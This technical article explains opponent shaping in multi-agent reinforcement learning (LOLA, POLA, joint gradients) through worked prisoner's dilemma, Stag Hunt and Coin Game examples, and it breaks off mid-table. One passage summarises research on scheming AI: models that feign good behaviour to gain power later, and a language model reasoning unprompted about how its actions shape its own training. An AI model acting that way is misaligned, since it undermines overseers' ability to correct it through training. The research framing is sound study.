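# Opponent shaping in self-play: learners that differentiate through a copy's updates

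## Self-play, learning steps and where an episode ends

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Ordinary learners treat the other players as a fixed part of that environment. An opponent-shaping learner takes into account that the other players are also learning, and chooses its behaviour partly to influence what they learn. The term "opponent" is a convention, and the methods apply to games with room for cooperation as much as to pure contests. The field began with LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

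Researchers often run such a learner against itself, which is called self-play. The term is used loosely, and *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to play against past versions of a learner as well as current ones. Opponent shaping is more complicated in self-play than against a simpler learner, because the copy shapes the learner while the learner shapes the copy. Depending on the set-up, the two may have different parameters, separate but equal parameters, or a single shared set. This makes it hard to say which future rewards the learner is optimising.

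### One game and one simple learner

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. In the version that Foerster and colleagues use, mutual cooperation pays each player −1 and mutual defection pays each −2. If only one of them defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. When a player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, the player's expected payoff works out at

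V(p, q) = −2 − p + 2q.

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1, whatever the other player does, and raises the other player's payoff by 2. Each player therefore does better by defecting, but when both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Other payoffs would also work. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) gives the usual conditions: the payoff is highest for defecting on a cooperator, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector. The repeated game also requires that a player gets a higher total from two rounds of mutual cooperation than from one round of exploiting the other player and one of being exploited (here −2 against −3). Otherwise the players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

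In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A memory-one policy depends only on the previous round, so five probabilities describe it completely: the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Tit-for-tat, the best-known example, cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move, so each of its five probabilities is 0 or 1.

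A player's return is the sum of its rewards over the whole game, with each successive round's reward multiplied by another factor of γ, the discount factor. Foerster and colleagues set γ at 0.96, so a reward 25 rounds away counts for about 36 per cent of its original value. Multiplying the sum by 1 − γ puts it on the scale of a single round's reward. On that scale, two tit-for-tat players get −1 each and two unconditional defectors get −2 each. An unconditional defector playing against tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for a scaled return of −1.92, whereas steady cooperation would have given −1. Whether cooperation gives a higher return than defection therefore depends on the other player's policy.

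Learning means changing the policy. A learner stores its policy as a list of numbers, its parameters: one for each of the five probabilities in the iterated dilemma, or the weights of a neural network in a larger game. In a symmetric game, where both seats offer the same moves and payoffs, a single function V(x, y) gives the return of a player with parameters x against one with parameters y, and the other player's return is then V(y, x). Write V₁ for the derivative of V in its first argument, the player's own parameters, and V₂ for the derivative in its second, the other player's. A naive learner follows the gradient of its own return and treats the other player as fixed:

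x ← x + δ V₁(x, y),

where δ is a small step size. One such change is a learning step.

Outside small games nobody has a formula for V, so the learner has to estimate V₁ from play, as policy-gradient methods do. The simplest of these, REINFORCE, finds the direction of parameter change that would make each chosen action more likely and weights it by the reward that followed. Actions with good consequences become more frequent, and the average of these weighted directions over many games approaches the true gradient.

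In their policy-gradient experiments, Foerster and colleagues update the policies only between episodes. They compare this to a fleet of self-driving cars whose pooled data is occasionally used to train and deploy a new policy. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners ended with an average of −1.98 per round, which is mutual defection almost throughout. They defect because a randomly chosen policy does not systematically react to what the other player did, so at the start of learning an extra act of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 1 immediately and, on average, brings no later gain.

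That result applies to gradient learners. Some other learners can cooperate without a model of their opponent. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, can converge in self-play to a cooperative policy called Pavlov. Pavlov cooperates after any round in which both players made the same move and defects after any other round.

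### What counts as a copy

In the minimal sense, a copy is an opponent that runs the same learning rule. Two LOLA learners that start from different random parameters are copies in this sense, even though they can end up with quite different policies.

If the two players also start from equal parameters, they stay equal throughout learning. Let g(x, y) be the change that the learning rule makes to a player at x whose opponent is at y. In a symmetric game, the first player moves to x + g(x, y) and the second to y + g(y, x), with the same function g for both. When x equals y, the two changes are identical, so the players are still equal after that step and, by the same argument, after every later one. This holds for any deterministic g, so it applies to both naive learners and shapers if they use exact gradients.

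Sampling can make the two players' parameters differ after a single step. Suppose they play one round of the dilemma, and each cooperates with probability ½, given by a sigmoid of its single parameter. The derivative of the log-probability of the chosen action is then +½ for cooperating and −½ for defecting. If the first player cooperates and the second defects, REINFORCE changes the first player's parameter by δ × (−3) × ½ = −1.5δ. The second player's payoff is 0, so its parameter does not change. The parameters now differ, even though each player's average change over the four equally likely outcomes is −0.25δ, exactly the step the true gradient gives.

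Whether the gap then closes or widens depends on the game. For naive learners with one parameter each, every step multiplies a small gap by about 1 + δ(V₁₁ − V₁₂), where V₁₁ is the curvature of a player's return in its own parameter and V₁₂ is the cross-derivative, which measures how the benefit of changing one player's parameter varies with the other player's. If that factor exceeds 1, two equal copies stay together in exact arithmetic, but the slightest noise drives them apart.

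When players share parameters, no gap can open between them, because one parameter vector plays every seat and each update, including its noise, changes all the players. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) gives a short proof that in a symmetric game with a symmetric starting position, the two seats then have equal expected returns, though one seat can still beat the other in any given episode. The naive rule, however, no longer makes sense. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) notes that the rule requires a derivative with respect to one player's parameters alone, which doesn't exist when parameters are shared.

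Identical players also occur outside the laboratory. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) lists reasons to expect them, including the mass production of robots such as self-driving cars and parameter sharing between networks. The cars also show why the different kinds of copy need separate treatment. If the manufacturer pools the data and sends the same new policy to every car, the fleet has tied parameters. If each car leaves the factory with the same policy but goes on learning from its own trips, the cars are copies with equal starts, and their policies will drift apart.

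### Which rewards an update counts

A policy can have consequences long after the next learning step, but a gradient need not contain any term for them. Consider two naive learners at x₀ and y₀ who play an episode, take one learning step each, and play again at x₁ and y₁. The first player's return in the second episode is V(x₁, y₁). It depends on x₀ partly through the player's own next parameters, because x₁ = x₀ + δV₁(x₀, y₀), and partly through the opponent's, because y₁ = y₀ + δV₁(y₀, x₀) and so the direction in which the opponent learns depends on whom it has just played. With one parameter per player, the chain rule gives the whole effect:

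dV(x₁, y₁)/dx₀ = V₁(x₁, y₁) · [1 + δV₁₁(x₀, y₀)] + V₂(x₁, y₁) · δV₁₂(y₀, x₀).

The naive learner's update is δV₁(x₀, y₀), which does not account for the effect of x₀ on the rewards of the second episode.

A learner's effective episode is the set of rewards whose dependence on the current parameters is included in its update. Each reward is identified by its learning step and seat. For a naive learner, the effective episode contains only its own seat's rewards up to the next learning step, or only the current round's reward if γ = 0. If the update has no term for the current policy's effect on a reward, that reward is outside the effective episode, even if the effect is very large.

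Carlsmith (2023) draws a closely related distinction in *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether training could produce models that feign good behaviour in order to gain power later. The "incentivised episode" is the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about the results of its actions. If training runs from January to July 2023, no gradient can respond to what happens after July, so the incentivised episode is at most six months long and may be far shorter. The "intuitive episode" is any natural-looking unit that the designers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The two often coincide, but confirming that they do requires examining the details of the training process. For example, training by default pressures a language model to prepare for later tokens, even if the designers call the prediction of each token an "episode".

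The effective episode has to be wider than Carlsmith's incentivised episode because it must also include consequences that affect the gradient before they occur. Carlsmith counts only consequences that occur first and influence the gradient afterwards. If a supervisor foresees where an action will lead and rewards it immediately, the foreseen result affects the update before it has happened, and Carlsmith deliberately excludes such cases. Opponent shaping depends on them. LOLA's gradient contains a term for the opponent's next learning step before the opponent has taken it, so a definition limited to past consequences would leave out the feature that distinguishes the method.

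Both notions describe the pressure that training applies, but the trained model may have aims that extend further in time. In one of Carlsmith's examples, training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes, but the model might come to want gold coins for all time, because that aim earns just as much reward. A policy can also take future updates into account when the update rule does not. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report for Apollo Research that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will influence training updates and its later behaviour.

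### A dilemma against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested the difference between influence and accounting experimentally. They were worried about systems that improve their scores by changing the world that supplies their inputs. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks better by learning about its users, or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. They call such an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and "revealed" if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience.

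Their test game is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. To get the rewards, they add 1 to the usual payoffs and divide the result by 2.

| Own move now | Other player's move, or own previous move | Prisoner's dilemma | Krueger and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | −1 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −3 | −1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | ½ |
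| Defect | Defect | −2 | −½ |

An agent that cooperates with constant probability p earns an average of (p − 1)/2 per round, so it does best in the long run by always cooperating. But the agent learns by REINFORCE with γ = 0, which weights each action only by the reward from the same round. Having cooperated in the previous round adds 1 to that reward whichever action the agent takes now, so this 1 cancels out of the average update. Cooperating now lowers that reward by ½, and because only this effect remains, the gradient points toward defection.

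Carlsmith discusses a similar game in which an agent can take 1 for itself or leave 10 to the next day's agent. An agent that inherits a cooperative past gets more reward than it expected, and Carlsmith is unsure whether this reinforces the policy that brought it there. With REINFORCE in the game of Krueger and colleagues, the extra reward adds noise to the learning but no bias. The agent draws its new action afresh from the policy, so the extra reward strengthens defection just as readily as cooperation.

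The experiment confirmed this, as the short-sighted learners almost never came to cooperate without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as the outer loop. It runs many learners in parallel and, after every interval of T steps, replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, including their parameters, then randomly perturbs the learning rates. It ranked learners by their reward in the last step of the interval. The inner learners still had γ = 0 and the reward function was unchanged, but in large populations with short intervals the agents often ended up cooperating with their future selves.

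Part of the explanation is that selection works on a longer time-scale than the inner gradient. To isolate this effect, the experimenters replaced the population with a second REINFORCE loop that adjusted the parameters to raise the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. Summing over more than one step had brought the later steps inside the effective episode. The innermost update rule alone therefore does not determine the effective episode if an outer process also changes the parameters.

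Population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, however, where the longer time-scale cannot be the reason. Krueger and colleagues point instead to a correlation between an agent's current and previous moves. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too, so cooperators tend to be in better circumstances, and selection favours them. The same correlation can mislead Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. Because the agent mostly repeats its last move, its estimate for each action comes chiefly from rounds in which it had made the same move before, and in those rounds cooperation (0) looks better than defection (−½). With a cooperative first state and a planted bad memory of defecting, the Q-learners settled into cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without that start, they always learned to defect. The result still shows a limit of gradient accounting,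 because a learner that estimates values from correlated experience can act as if it counted later rewards even when no term in its update does so.

They tried rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when one agent gave something up for the future, a different agent got the benefit. Cooperation fell nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, although it still reached as much as 20 per cent with 10 learners and T = 1. The rotation did not help in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further. Carlsmith adds that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, and the dependence on population size in these toy games is consistent with this.

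The past self in this game is a copy that has already moved. In ordinary self-play, the copy is present, has its own seat and rewards, and will take its own learning step after the episode. An opponent-shaping learner differentiates through that step, which adds terms to its gradient that the naive rule lacks. When the other player is a copy, do those terms extend the effective episode to later learning steps, to other seats, or to both?

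## Two LOLA learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

A naive learner improves V(x, y), its return against the opponent's present policy. A LOLA learner tries to improve its return against the policy the opponent will have after one more learning step. To predict that step, Foerster and colleagues assume that the opponent is naive, so that an opponent at y moves by

Δy = η V₁(y, x).

Here η is the look-ahead rate, the step size that the learner assumes its opponent uses. The LOLA learner follows the gradient of V(x, y + Δy). Because Δy depends on x, changing x affects this return both directly and through the opponent's update.

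### The gradient, term by term

If the opponent's step is small, a first-order expansion gives

V(x, y + Δy) ≈ V(x, y) + V₂(x, y) Δy.

Substituting the naive step for Δy and differentiating with respect to x, with one parameter per player, gives

V₁(x, y) + η V₁₂(x, y) V₁(y, x) + η V₂(x, y) V₁₂(y, x).

V₁(x, y) is the naive gradient. The look-ahead term, η V₁₂(x, y) V₁(y, x), corrects it for the opponent's predicted move. For example, if that move will make cooperating less rewarding, the term lowers the learner's incentive to cooperate. The shaping term, η V₂(x, y) V₁₂(y, x), combines two effects. V₁₂(y, x) measures how the learner's parameter changes the opponent's gradient, and therefore the opponent's update. V₂(x, y) measures how much the learner gains or loses when the opponent's parameter changes.

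The original paper left out the look-ahead term. Foerster and colleagues wanted to study shaping, so they treated V₂(x, y) as a constant when differentiating and left the effect of this choice to future work. Their update is

x ← x + δ [V₁(x, y) + η V₂(x, y) V₁₂(y, x)].

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) put the look-ahead term back in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*. Another variant skips the expansion and differentiates V(x, y + Δy) directly. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) use this form in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* and find that it generally gives better and more consistent results.

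### Which rewards the shaping term adds

The direct form is the easiest to compare with the full effect of x₀ on the next episode. Take η = δ and write y₁ for the opponent's predicted position. The LOLA gradient is then

V₁(x₀, y₁) + V₂(x₀, y₁) · δV₁₂(y₀, x₀).

The full effect for two naive learners contains the same path through the opponent's parameters, but it has x₁ in place of x₀ in V₁ and V₂, and it multiplies the first term by 1 + δV₁₁(x₀, y₀). Both differences arise because LOLA holds the learner's own parameters fixed at x₀. The shaping term therefore extends the effective episode by one learning step, but only for the learner's own return, and it counts the next episode's return only to the extent that the current policy changes it through the opponent. The learner's gradient uses the opponent's return only to predict the opponent's update, and gives the opponent's rewards no weight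 for their own sake. LOLA also ignores every episode after the next, a limitation that *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists alongside the need to know the opponent's learning rule.

The objective also gets the timing slightly wrong. Letcher and colleagues point out that it treats the opponent's step as a response to the learner's new parameters, but the two players update simultaneously. The opponent first encounters the new parameters in the next episode and can only respond to them in its following step.

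In the one-round dilemma, the opponent's gradient is −1 whatever the learner does, so the cross-derivative is zero, both correction terms vanish, and two LOLA learners defect just as naive learners do. To influence what the opponent learns, a learner needs a policy that reacts to what the opponent does.

### Why reciprocity pays against a learner

A simplified version of the iterated game shows how this works. Suppose the opponent cooperates with the same probability q in every round. From the second round on, the learner cooperates with probability a if the opponent has just cooperated and with probability b if it has just defected. The difference r = a − b measures how strongly the learner reciprocates. One extra act of cooperation costs the opponent 1 immediately and raises the learner's chance of cooperating in the next round by r, which is worth 2r to the opponent one round later. On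 the scale of a single round's reward, the opponent's gradient in q is therefore

−1 + 2γr.

With γ = 0.96, this is positive once r exceeds about 0.52. An opponent that follows its own gradient will learn to cooperate with a learner whose r is above this threshold and to defect if it is below. The threshold is the same if the opponent also reciprocates, because the later effects of the original act scale the same sum without changing its sign.

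Let a, b and q all start at ½, and treat these probabilities as the parameters. The naive gradient is −γ/2 for both a and b, because cooperating lowers the learner's payoff in either case. The opponent's cooperation is worth 2 to the learner at this point, and the opponent's gradient rises by 2γ per unit of a and falls by 2γ per unit of b. The shaping term is thus +4γη for a and −4γη for b. If η is greater than ⅛, the learner raises a and lowers b, moving toward tit-for-tat. Zhao and colleagues observed the same pattern in the full memory-one game. When policies started nearly random and the look-ahead rate was large enough, LOLA always moved toward a policy of cooperating if and only if the opponent had cooperated in the previous round.

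Raising a lowers the learner's reward in the current episode. The learner recovers this loss if the opponent, having found that cooperation was rewarded and defection punished, cooperates more in the next one. Against an opponent with a fixed policy, it would not recover the loss. The look-ahead term alone cannot produce the same behaviour. It accounts for the opponent being about to cooperate less, which means the learner will reward cooperation less often and so lose less by raising a, but it will still lose some reward.

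### What a LOLA learner gets wrong about its copy

*Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) points out that LOLA, when it plays itself, wrongly assumes that its opponent is a naive learner and that its own parameters will stay fixed while the opponent updates.

The first error is that the learner predicts the copy will move by ηV₁(y, x), when the copy actually moves by δ[V₁(y, x) + ηV₂(y, x)V₁₂(x, y)]. With η = δ, the prediction omits exactly the copy's shaping term. If the two players have equal parameters, this term equals the learner's own shaping term, so each player's prediction of the other leaves out the same correction that the player makes to its own update.

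The second error is also easiest to see between equal copies. With exact gradients, they always take identical steps. Yet each evaluates its return at (x, y + Δy), where only the opponent has moved. Equal copies never reach such a pair of policies unless the predicted step is zero.

In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. This does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, because the copy's unpredicted shaping also moves the copy toward reciprocity, and a player facing a reciprocator does better by cooperating. In the tandem game, however, Letcher and colleagues prove that LOLA can only settle at points that are worse for both players. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version, which predicts a LOLA step instead of a naive one.

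### Self-play in the two matrix games

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners and pairs of LOLA learners 50 times each on two repeated games. In one set of experiments, the learners used exact gradients, calculated from a formula for the return of any two memory-one policies. In the other, they estimated their gradients from batches of 4,000 sampled episodes. To estimate the cross-derivative, LOLA multiplies the opponent's reward in each round by the log-probability gradients of all the actions that each player has taken so far. This estimate is correct on average but noisy.

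| Pair and type of gradient | Tit-for-tat, prisoner's dilemma | Return per round, prisoner's dilemma | Nash equilibrium, matching pennies | Standard deviation of returns, matching pennies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% | 0.06 |

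In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA learners earned close to −1, the payoff for steady mutual cooperation. Most cooperated in the first round, and if one player defected while the other cooperated, the cooperator usually defected in the next round while the defector went back to cooperating. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the researchers were surprised to see tit-for-tat emerge, since the update rule does not specify it.

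The tit-for-tat percentages seem to measure how closely the policies resemble tit-for-tat in each situation, not the share of runs or policies that play it. Fifty runs produce 100 policies, so either share would be a whole-number percentage, and 20.8% is not. Also, if a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated through tit-for-tat, their average return would have been about −1.8, which doesn't match the reported return. The returns are better evidence of cooperation than these percentages.

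Letcher and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 runs. Their LOLA learners, which had both correction terms, mostly played tit-for-tat, while learners with the look-ahead term but no shaping term mostly defected. The original LOLA learners had the shaping term but no look-ahead term and also played tit-for-tat, so the shaping term is the cause of tit-for-tat here.

Foerster and colleagues also paired LOLA with a naive learner, using exact gradients and a step size of 0.5. LOLA received −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. In the same experiment, two naive learners received −1.99 each and two LOLA learners −1.04 each. A player therefore did better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever rule the other player used. LOLA also did better against a copy of itself than against a naive learner, the kind of opponent it was designed to predict.

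In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. At the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. Let u and v be the deviations of the two players' probabilities of heads from ½. The first player's expected payoff per round is then 4uv, and the second's is −4uv. Naive learners circle the equilibrium and drift away from it, since each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + 16δ². The shaping term adds −16ηu to the first player's gradient and −16ηv to the second's. This pulls both players back toward ½, because an opponent can profit by learning to exploit any deviation. With η = δ, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − 16η² + 256η⁴, so the players converge as long as η is below ¼.

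Matching pennies is weaker evidence for shaping than the prisoner's dilemma. The look-ahead term and the shaping term are equal in any zero-sum game, so a learner with only the look-ahead term would get the same stabilising effect.

### The Coin Game and inferred opponents

The Coin Game is a harder test, in which cooperating or defecting takes several moves. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid where one coin at a time appears, coloured red or blue at random. An agent collects a coin by moving onto it and gets 1 point whatever the colour. If the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If a fraction f of the collected coins match the collector's colour, each coin adds an average of 1 − 2(1 − f) = 2f − 1 to the agents' combined score. Agents that take every coin they can reach have f = ½, so their combined score averages zero.

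The agents used recurrent neural networks and sampled gradients. Over 10 runs, naive agents collected coins regardless of colour, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. Together, the two LOLA agents gained about 0.6 points per coin, out of a possible 1.

Up to this point, each LOLA agent could read its opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues then removed this access and had each agent infer the opponent's policy from its behaviour, which they call opponent modelling. The learner fits a policy model to the opponent's recent actions by maximum likelihood, then uses the model's parameters in the LOLA update in place of the opponent's. With opponent modelling, the share of own-colour coins dropped to about 60 per cent, which reduced the combined gain to about 0.2 points per coin.

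Foerster and colleagues attribute the drop to noise and bias in the inferred parameters. They add that one can never infer a network's exact parameters from its behaviour, because many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Reordering the hidden units, for example, changes the list of weights but not the network's actions.

The exact percentages are not reliable. Zhao and colleagues report that the original code resolved every tie over a coin in favour of the red agent, and that bugs like this one make the original results irreproducible. In their corrected version, with different networks and shorter episodes, LOLA agents quickly learned to defect. The computation LOLA requires also makes it hard to use with large networks. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) calls it impractical for language models because that computation grows with the square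 of the number of parameters.

### Same behaviour, different parameters

Zhao and colleagues showed that the choice of parameters matters even without noise. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability ½. If its parameter is that probability, a naive step changes the probability by η times the slope of its return. If its parameter is the log-odds of cooperating, the same rule with the same η changes the probability by only about a sixteenth as much. The opponent's current behavior is the same in both cases, but LOLA predicts different learning steps for it and so makes different updates.

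With several parameters, the direction of the step can change as well as its size. Zhao and colleagues rewrote the usual five-parameter policy so that one parameter, for the situation where the learner had cooperated and the opponent had defected, affected all five situations. In each of the other four, the log-odds of cooperating became that situation's own parameter minus twice the shared one. The new form can express the same policies, but pressure to defect in those four situations now raises the shared parameter, and with it the chance of cooperating after being exploited. LOLA learners ended up cooperating 96 per cent of the time after being exploited and never in the other situations, which is almost the reverse of sensible retaliation.

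Proximal LOLA, or POLA, removes this dependence by measuring the size of a step in terms of behaviour. The learner picks the new policy x′ that maximises

V(x′, y′) − β_out D(x, x′),

where y′ is the opponent's predicted response to x′, chosen to maximise

V(y′, x′) − β_in D(y, y′).

D measures how differently two policies behave, and the two β values set the penalty for changing behaviour. These expressions depend only on behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues could prove that if policies behave identically, their updated versions also behave identically, provided each maximisation has a single solution. LOLA is the special case in which the learner uses a linear approximation of each return and measures distance between parameters instead of behaviours.

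Solving the two maximisations exactly is usually infeasible, so in practice POLA computes each update by taking many small gradient steps on the penalised objectives. Zhao and colleagues compared it with LOLA in self-play on the iterated dilemma, using exact returns. The table below gives the average probability of cooperation over 20 runs. "Exploited" means the player cooperated while the other defected, and "exploiter" means the reverse.

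| Rule and policy parameters | First round | Both cooperated | Exploited | Exploiter | Both defected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOLA, one per situation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, rewritten | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| POLA, one per situation | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
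| POLA, rewritten | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

When the policy had one parameter per situation, LOLA learned perfect tit-for-tat without POLA's correction. POLA outperformed LOLA with the other two parameterizations, although its neural networks retaliated against only about half of their opponents' defections. The practical version of POLA is an approximation, so it still depends somewhat on how the policy is parameterized.

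A separate experiment changed only each learner's model of its opponent. The players kept one parameter per situation, and the models reproduced their behaviour exactly. With a reparameterised opponent model, LOLA learners cooperated in 8 per cent of first rounds and in 23 per cent of rounds after mutual cooperation, compared with 85 and 100 per cent for POLA learners. So even a perfect model of the opponent's behaviour is not enough for LOLA if the model is parameterised the wrong way.

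Zhao and colleagues then tested recurrent networks that could remember the whole game, running each method 10 times. In the iterated dilemma, POLA pairs almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a program that always defected, while LOLA pairs often ended in permanent defection. In the Coin Game, POLA pairs came close to the highest cooperative score, and they did only slightly worse when they had to infer the opponent's policy. *Best Response Shaping* also describes POLA as learning cooperation that others cannot exploit in both games. POLA requires a great deal of simulated play, because each update in these experiments took 200 outer steps and each step needed three new batches of games.

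Like LOLA, POLA wrongly predicts that its copy will make a naive update, though POLA predicts a proximal one. It also does not always cooperate sooner than LOLA. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, ran opponent-modelling versions of both rules against copies of themselves for 50 matches of the iterated dilemma, with one update after each match. On a scale from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best, LOLA scored 0.428, POLA 0.058 and the naive learner 0.031. The POLA entrant was their own adaptation, and the scores average over all 50 matches, so slow learning lowers a method's score even if it eventually cooperates. The policies also had one parameter per situation, and LOLA had already learned tit-for-tat with policies of this form without POLA's correction.

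## One set of parameters in both seats

Two LOLA learners with equal parameters always take the same step, yet each calculates its gradient as if only the other were about to move. A learner designed to face an identical copy could use that fact most directly by letting one parameter vector θ play both seats and differentiating V(θ, θ) with respect to every occurrence of θ. The result is the joint gradient, which accounts for changes in the other seat's behaviour without predicting any learning step.

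### Three gradients at the same point

Suppose that each player has a single parameter and that both parameters equal θ. Let a = V₁(θ, θ) be the slope of a player's return in its own parameter, b = V₂(θ, θ) the slope in the other player's parameter, and c = V₁₂(θ, θ) the cross-derivative. A naive learner follows a. Setting x = y = θ in the LOLA gradient with both correction terms gives

a + ηca + ηcb = a + ηc(a + b).

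For tied parameters, the chain rule gives

dV(θ, θ)/dθ = a + b.

LOLA's correction is therefore the joint gradient multiplied by ηc. Collecting the terms in a and b shows how much weight the other seat gets. When c is positive, the LOLA gradient points the same way as a + wb, where

w = ηc / (1 + ηc).

The naive gradient has w = 0 and the joint gradient has w = 1. LOLA lies between them, and it approaches the joint gradient as the look-ahead rate grows. (A negative c turns the correction against the joint gradient, which causes the failures in the next section.)

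With many parameters, a and b become vectors and c becomes a matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the effect of the other player's parameter j on the slope in a player's own parameter i. The naive and joint gradients are still a and a + b, but the LOLA gradient is

a + η(Ca + Cᵀb).

The general matrix formula of Letcher and colleagues reduces to this when the players are equal. It simplifies to a + ηC(a + b) only if C is symmetric, so the one-parameter formula can be wrong when there are several parameters. In a symmetric zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, b = −a and Cᵀ = −C. With one parameter, c must therefore be 0, so LOLA copies learn exactly as naive copies do. With several parameters, the correction is 2ηCa, which can be nonzero.

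### Two games by hand

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, V(p, q) = −2 − p + 2q, so a = −1, b = 2 and c = 0. LOLA copies therefore defect at every look-ahead rate and get −2 each, but the joint gradient a + b is +1. A learner that follows the joint gradient raises p, and with it V(p, p) = −2 + p, until it always cooperates and each seat gets −1. If a learner with tied parameters follows the gradient a instead, each step of size δ lowers the return of both seats by δ.

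The Stag Hunt has a positive cross-derivative, so there LOLA can make a difference. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A stag pays each hunter 4 if both go after it and nothing to a hunter who goes alone, while a hare always pays 3. If p and q are now the probabilities of choosing stag, then

V(p, q) = 4pq + 3(1 − p).

When both copies are at p, a = 4p − 3, b = 4p and c = 4. Joint stag and joint hare are both Nash equilibria, and the question is which one the copies reach.

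| Rule | Gradient at p | Copies move to stag from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 4p − 3 | p > 0.75 |
| LOLA, η = 0.1 | 7.2p − 4.2 | p > 0.583 |
| LOLA, any η | (4 + 32η)p − (3 + 12η) | p > (3 + 12η)/(4 + 32η) |
| Joint | 8p − 3 | p > 0.375 |

If both copies start at p = 0.6, the naive gradient is −0.6, because hare is the better choice against a partner who hunts stag only 60 per cent of the time. With η = 0.1, LOLA's look-ahead term subtracts another 0.24 to account for the partner's expected drift toward hare, and the shaping term adds 0.96 because choosing stag more often gives the partner a reason to do the same. The total is +0.12, so the copies move slowly to stag. The joint gradient at the same point is much larger, at +1.8.

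LOLA's threshold tends to 0.375 as η grows, the same as for the joint gradient. That limit is partly an artefact, because the first-order expansion behind the formula is exact in this game only while the predicted probability stays between 0 and 1. At p = 0.4 and η = 1, LOLA predicts that the partner will choose stag with probability −1. If the learner cuts off its predictions at 0, the threshold falls only to about 0.46, at a look-ahead rate of about 0.40. It then rises again, because a small change in the learner's own policy has no effect on a prediction that is held at 0.

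The original version of LOLA, which lacks the look-ahead term, follows a + ηcb. Its threshold in the Stag Hunt is 3/(4 + 16η), which is 0.375 at η = 0.25 and falls toward zero as η grows. This version of LOLA can therefore give the other seat more weight than the joint gradient does.

The choice of parameters affects LOLA here, as it did in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. If each hunter's parameter is the log-odds of choosing stag, LOLA's threshold at η = 0.1 is about 0.74, hardly better than the naive threshold. The naive and joint thresholds do not change.

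In both games, a player benefits when the other seat cooperates, but LOLA counts that benefit only to the extent that the learner can influence what the opponent learns. In the dilemma the learner has no such influence, so b drops out. With tied parameters, the same update changes the other seat's behaviour immediately, so b enters at full weight whatever the value of c. LOLA therefore accounts for effects on the opponent's next learning step, while the joint gradient counts effects that arise through the other seat within the current episode.

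### How self-play assigns credit

A program can use one network for both seats without following the joint gradient, depending on how it assigns credit. In ordinary self-play with REINFORCE, the program multiplies the log-probability gradients of each seat's actions by that seat's own return. This estimates the effect of changing one seat's actions while the other's policy stays the same, so the average over the two seats is a. If the program instead multiplies the log-probability gradients of both seats by one seat's return, the average is a + b.

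The difference appears in the earlier sampling example of the one-round dilemma when one policy plays both seats. The policy cooperates with probability ½, and its log-probability gradient is +½ for cooperating and −½ for defecting.

| Moves of seats 1 and 2 | Returns | Update from own returns, averaged over seats | Update from seat 1's return for both seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
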